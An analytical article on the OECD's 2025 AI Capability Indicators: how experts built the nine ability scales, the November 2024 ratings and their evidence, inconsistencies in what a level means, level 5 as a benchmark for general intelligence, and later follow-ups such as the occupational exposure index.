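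Human tests had an even smaller role in the indicators the OECD published in 2025. The OECD wrote that researchers had occasionally used human tests to evaluate AI, but that these were mainly useful for inspiring new tests designed for AI. Ideally, it would have had formal tests with comparable results for people and machines at every level. Many areas have no such tests, so it used whatever evidence it could find, including competitions and studies of individual systems, and relied on expert judgement to fill the gaps. *PISA-Bench* (2025) turns a human test into an AI benchmark, using example questions from PISA to test models that handle both images and text.

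The new method can cover many more skills than PIAAC, including social and physical ones. But it lacks the large, representative samples of people that had made PIAAC attractive. Without them, the OECD can describe what AI does at a given level, but it can't count the workers who still outperform AI.

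## The nine AI Capability Indicators of 2025 and their ratings

The nine scales that Elliott had planned came out in beta in June 2025. Each divides one human ability into five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as finding web pages by keyword. At level 5, AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. These levels are unrelated to PIAAC levels.

### How the experts built the scales

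A separate team of specialists wrote the scale for each ability, and most teams had two to four members. Elena Messina alone wrote the scale for manipulation (handling objects), and Christian Lebiere alone wrote the one for knowledge, learning and memory, while 14 people wrote the one for social interaction. Five of these specialists had rated PIAAC questions in 2021: Anthony Cohn (vision), Kenneth Forbus (problem solving), Arthur Graesser and Yvette Graham (language), and José Hernández-Orallo (metacognition and critical thinking, which includes judging one's own reasoning).

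The teams identified what makes a task harder for AI, described five levels of difficulty, and collected evidence of which level AI had reached. For manipulation, difficulty depends on the object, the surroundings and constraints such as time. In the OECD's examples, a robot at level 1 moves boxes of cereal from fixed positions, at level 2 picks up toy blocks from a table, at level 3 sets the table for a meal, at level 4 unloads a dishwasher, and at level 5 helps a person get dressed.

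In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the work, some assessing the framework as a whole and others the scale in their own field. The review was only partly an outside check, because the reviewers and advisers the OECD thanks include Guillaume Avrin, Lucy Cheke, Britta Rüschoff and Ernest Davis, who had all contributed to the project's earlier work. Davis was one of the raters in the 2016 pilot.

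The OECD finalized the ratings in November 2024, seven months before it published them. It left a draft scale for consciousness out of the beta release and included it in a companion technical report.

### The ratings and the evidence behind them

The table gives the ratings from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* and the main evidence for each. GPT-4o was the OpenAI model that ChatGPT used at the time.

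| Scale | Indicator level, November 2024 | Typical system at that level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Chosen examples |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | Vision system of a high-end self-driving car | 120 sampled applications; judgements of 32 component capabilities |
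| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Chosen examples |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Three benchmarks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots | Literature, workshops and interviews |

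Vision has the most systematic evidence. The vision team sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and placed each one on the scale. Half were at level 2, a substantial number at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4, and none at level 5. The team also divided vision into 32 component capabilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion. It collected judgements of these components from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists, and ChatGPT, and their distribution was similar.

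A rating is meant to mark the highest level at which AI works robustly. Vision was rated level 3 because the few systems with some level 4 capabilities were not reliable enough. The sample favoured applications that already worked fairly well, which is reasonable when the aim is to find the best systems. Asking ChatGPT probably added little, because a language model's answers about computer vision come largely from the same literature the authors had reviewed.

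Creativity is also rated at level 3, but on much thinner evidence. No comprehensive benchmark exists, and researchers have defined human creativity in at least a hundred ways. The rating therefore relies on examples, mainly AlphaZero, a Google program from 2017 that found surprising strategies in chess and similar games. Winning games by unexpected strategies is one of the tasks listed at level 3. But the description of that level also requires a system to integrate ideas across domains, which a program that only plays board games does not do.

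The order of the creativity tasks is also doubtful, because writing a good wedding speech is at level 4, above arguing a point successfully in a political debate, which is at level 3.

For knowledge, learning and memory, Lebiere examined how AI systems are built and worked out what they could store, retrieve and learn. Level 4 requires a system to learn step by step from its experience, which a language model cannot do if it stops learning once its training ends. This kind of analysis can identify what a design rules out, but not how well a system does what its design allows. Lebiere described measurements that could assess this, but they had yet to be developed.

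The metacognition team came closer to a direct test. It took benchmarks on recognising which information a question requires, judging whether a fact is knowable, and weighing conflicting evidence. It then estimated how much metacognition each question demands and compared this with language models' performance. It names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were no longer new in November 2024. The detailed chapter puts them at "levels 2-3", while the overview gives a rating of 2.

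The top levels of the scales have the least evidence. Messina found no benchmarks that cover manipulation comprehensively at levels 4 or 5, and existing creativity benchmarks address only the lower levels. The scales depend on expert judgement at the higher levels, as Elliott had planned.

### Problem solving: planners and language models

Forbus and the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen based the problem-solving scale mainly on how much of the work someone has done before the system starts:

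- **Level 1:** the problem is fully specified in exact terms, such as equations or logical constraints.
- **Level 2:** the problem comes in the usual concepts of a professional field, and the system must combine calculation with qualitative reasoning, for example about how a situation could develop.
- **Level 3:** the problem comes in everyday language, as in a school word problem, and the system must turn it into a structured model itself.
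- **Level 4:** nobody states the problem, and the system has to notice it in a complex social situation and find an approach.
- **Level 5:** the problem is unstructured, involves several fields and interacts with other problems.

AI received its level 2 rating because of symbolic planners. To use one for deliveries, a programmer writes down where the trucks and parcels are, where the parcels must go, and which actions are possible, with the conditions and effects of each. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The experts judged that planners and related programs outperform people in narrow areas such as logistics. But a planner can't use a customer's email until someone translates it into this kind of formal description.

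A language model can read the email, which is a level 3 capability, but the experts judged language models too brittle for that level because the models hallucinate, or produce false information. The kinds of problem the models could handle were closer to level 1. The experts thought this also applied to the preview of o1, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model released in late 2024. The OECD left o3 and DeepSeek's R1, the next reasoning models, for the following edition.

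The rating of 2 therefore applies only to the planners, and doesn't show that another kind of system could already do part of level 3. It is also unclear why planners are at level 2, since the description of level 1 lists "planning and scheduling" among its tasks and mentions logical constraints. The planners' superhuman speed doesn't explain the rating, because the OECD's levels are supposed to differ in the kind of task and not just in performance.

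### What a level means

The OECD gives two different rules for awarding a level. In its chapter on method, the OECD writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. In the overview, it asks only for "most aspects". The choice of rule affects the rating for language. The experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 because the models hallucinated, reasoned poorly and could not learn dynamically. The models got level 3 because they met most of its other requirements, but they would have got level 2 under the stricter rule.

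The OECD adds that a specific system may lack some aspects of a level, since a rating describes the general state of the art. That would reconcile the two rules if different systems together covered the whole level. In language, though, the most advanced systems themselves had these gaps.

The same level number can be more demanding on one scale than on another. For example, AI overcomes hallucination at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges the discrepancy and may harmonise the scales in a later version.

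The human standard also varies between indicators. Level 5 in vision is ordinary human sight, while level 5 in manipulation is the work of a skilled person. In creativity, the general population is at level 4, and level 5 requires work comparable to that of world-class creators, such as an acclaimed bestseller. A machine at level 4 in both vision and creativity would be about as creative as most people but would see less well than they do. The OECD lists clearer human baselines among its next steps.

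Hernández-Orallo has since worked on a possible remedy. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a paper he co-wrote, object to loose claims of "human level" and propose tying each level to the share of the world's population that could do the task. If p is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

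L = −log_B(p).

With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. The researchers adjust B for each ability, using results from PISA and other tests. Because nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, they use a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, based on the results of the groups that took the test. They checked these estimates only within populations for which they had data. They used only text questions, so the method could not yet correct the scales for vision or manipulation.

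The nine ratings combine the abilities of different systems, such as a chatbot's language, a planner's problem solving and a factory robot's grip. No product in 2024 had all of these. Two systems can also reach the same level on one scale for different reasons. GPT-4o reached level 2 in social interaction because of its strong social memory, despite having no body, while AIBO did so because it has a body and basic social perception, although it is worse at solving social problems. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* acknowledges that the indicators are too broad for evaluating specific applications and recommends them for spotting larger shifts in work and education.

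All nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD warns that this clustering is an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. It put the steps AI had already achieved at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, so current systems were bound to end up near the middle. The steps also aren't necessarily equal in size, so a rating near the middle doesn't mean AI was about halfway to human ability. The scales are better suited to measuring change, which requires more than one set of ratings. If the descriptions stay fixed and a later panel moves vision from 3 to 4, AI vision has probably improved.

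Some of the people behind the scales have also questioned the use of expert ratings. In August 2026 Hernández-Orallo published *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) with Cheke and Marko Tešić, who had each advised the OECD or reviewed its scales. They argue that human judgements of what AI can do go out of date quickly, and that experts are more reliable when they describe their own work. They therefore asked 410 employees which of 18 cognitive capabilities matter most in their jobs, and estimated the capabilities of six AI systems from benchmark results.

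They object to judgements of AI in general, but the objection applies to the OECD's scales wherever experts filled gaps in the evidence. Their own method measures how important a capability is for a job but not how much of it the job requires, so a system can score well and still be unable to do the work.

### Level 5 as a mark of general intelligence

The OECD also proposes that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. It contrasts this with Google DeepMind's definition of a superhuman AGI, which "outperforms 100% of humans" at all tasks. The OECD considers such definitions too abstract to measure. Its own benchmark has the advantage of requiring more than language ability and showing governments which abilities AI still lacks.

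As an endpoint for AI, though, this standard is too strict in some places and too vague in others. Very few people would meet it, because it requires level 5 in creativity. Manipulation and robotic intelligence require a body, although the OECD's description of general intelligence mentions only cognitive and social abilities. A program that could do all office work and scientific research but had no hands would fail. Confirming that a system had passed would also be hard, because many of the upper levels have no tests.

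A system that reached level 5 on every scale would have a very strong claim to general intelligence, but one that fell short on a few scales might also qualify. This matters because the OECD wants to use the indicators to weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence when level 5 remains out of reach, and a robot's trouble with laundry is not evidence about the risks of a system that writes software.

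### After the beta release

The OECD planned a first update of the ratings for early 2026. It also wanted to launch a monthly survey of AI experts that year, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and to hold a workshop on new tests for levels that lacked them. It opened an online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks for review.

Neither the new ratings nor the expert panel appears to have come out by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted by February 2026, still describes the indicators as a beta version and lists updating them as one of the team's two priorities for the year. In June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured the indicators and one new product based on them, but no revised ratings or survey.

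That product, which the OECD (2026) published on 26 May, measures how exposed occupations are to AI. It compares the level an occupation requires on each of the nine scales with the level AI has reached, and summarises the differences in an "AI Capability Gap index", where a low value means high exposure. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), the index covers roughly 900 occupations. Office and administrative support has the smallest gap, at 0.8, followed by production work at 2.0, while legal and teaching occupations are at 5.8 and community and social services at 6.4. The OECD presents this as potential exposure, not as a forecast of job losses. The gaps probably reflect AI as it was in November 2024, since the OECD does not seem to have had newer published ratings to use. If AI were rated one level higher on the cognitive scales, high exposure would extend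 to computing, finance and parts of management, so a borderline decision like the one on language can affect the results for many occupations.

AI has advanced a great deal since the experts made their ratings. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. These scores can't be converted into OECD indicator levels, and they don't measure physical abilities such as manipulation. But the experts did not place language models at level 3 in problem solving because the models were too brittle with problems described in everyday language, which is how clients usually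 describe freelance projects.
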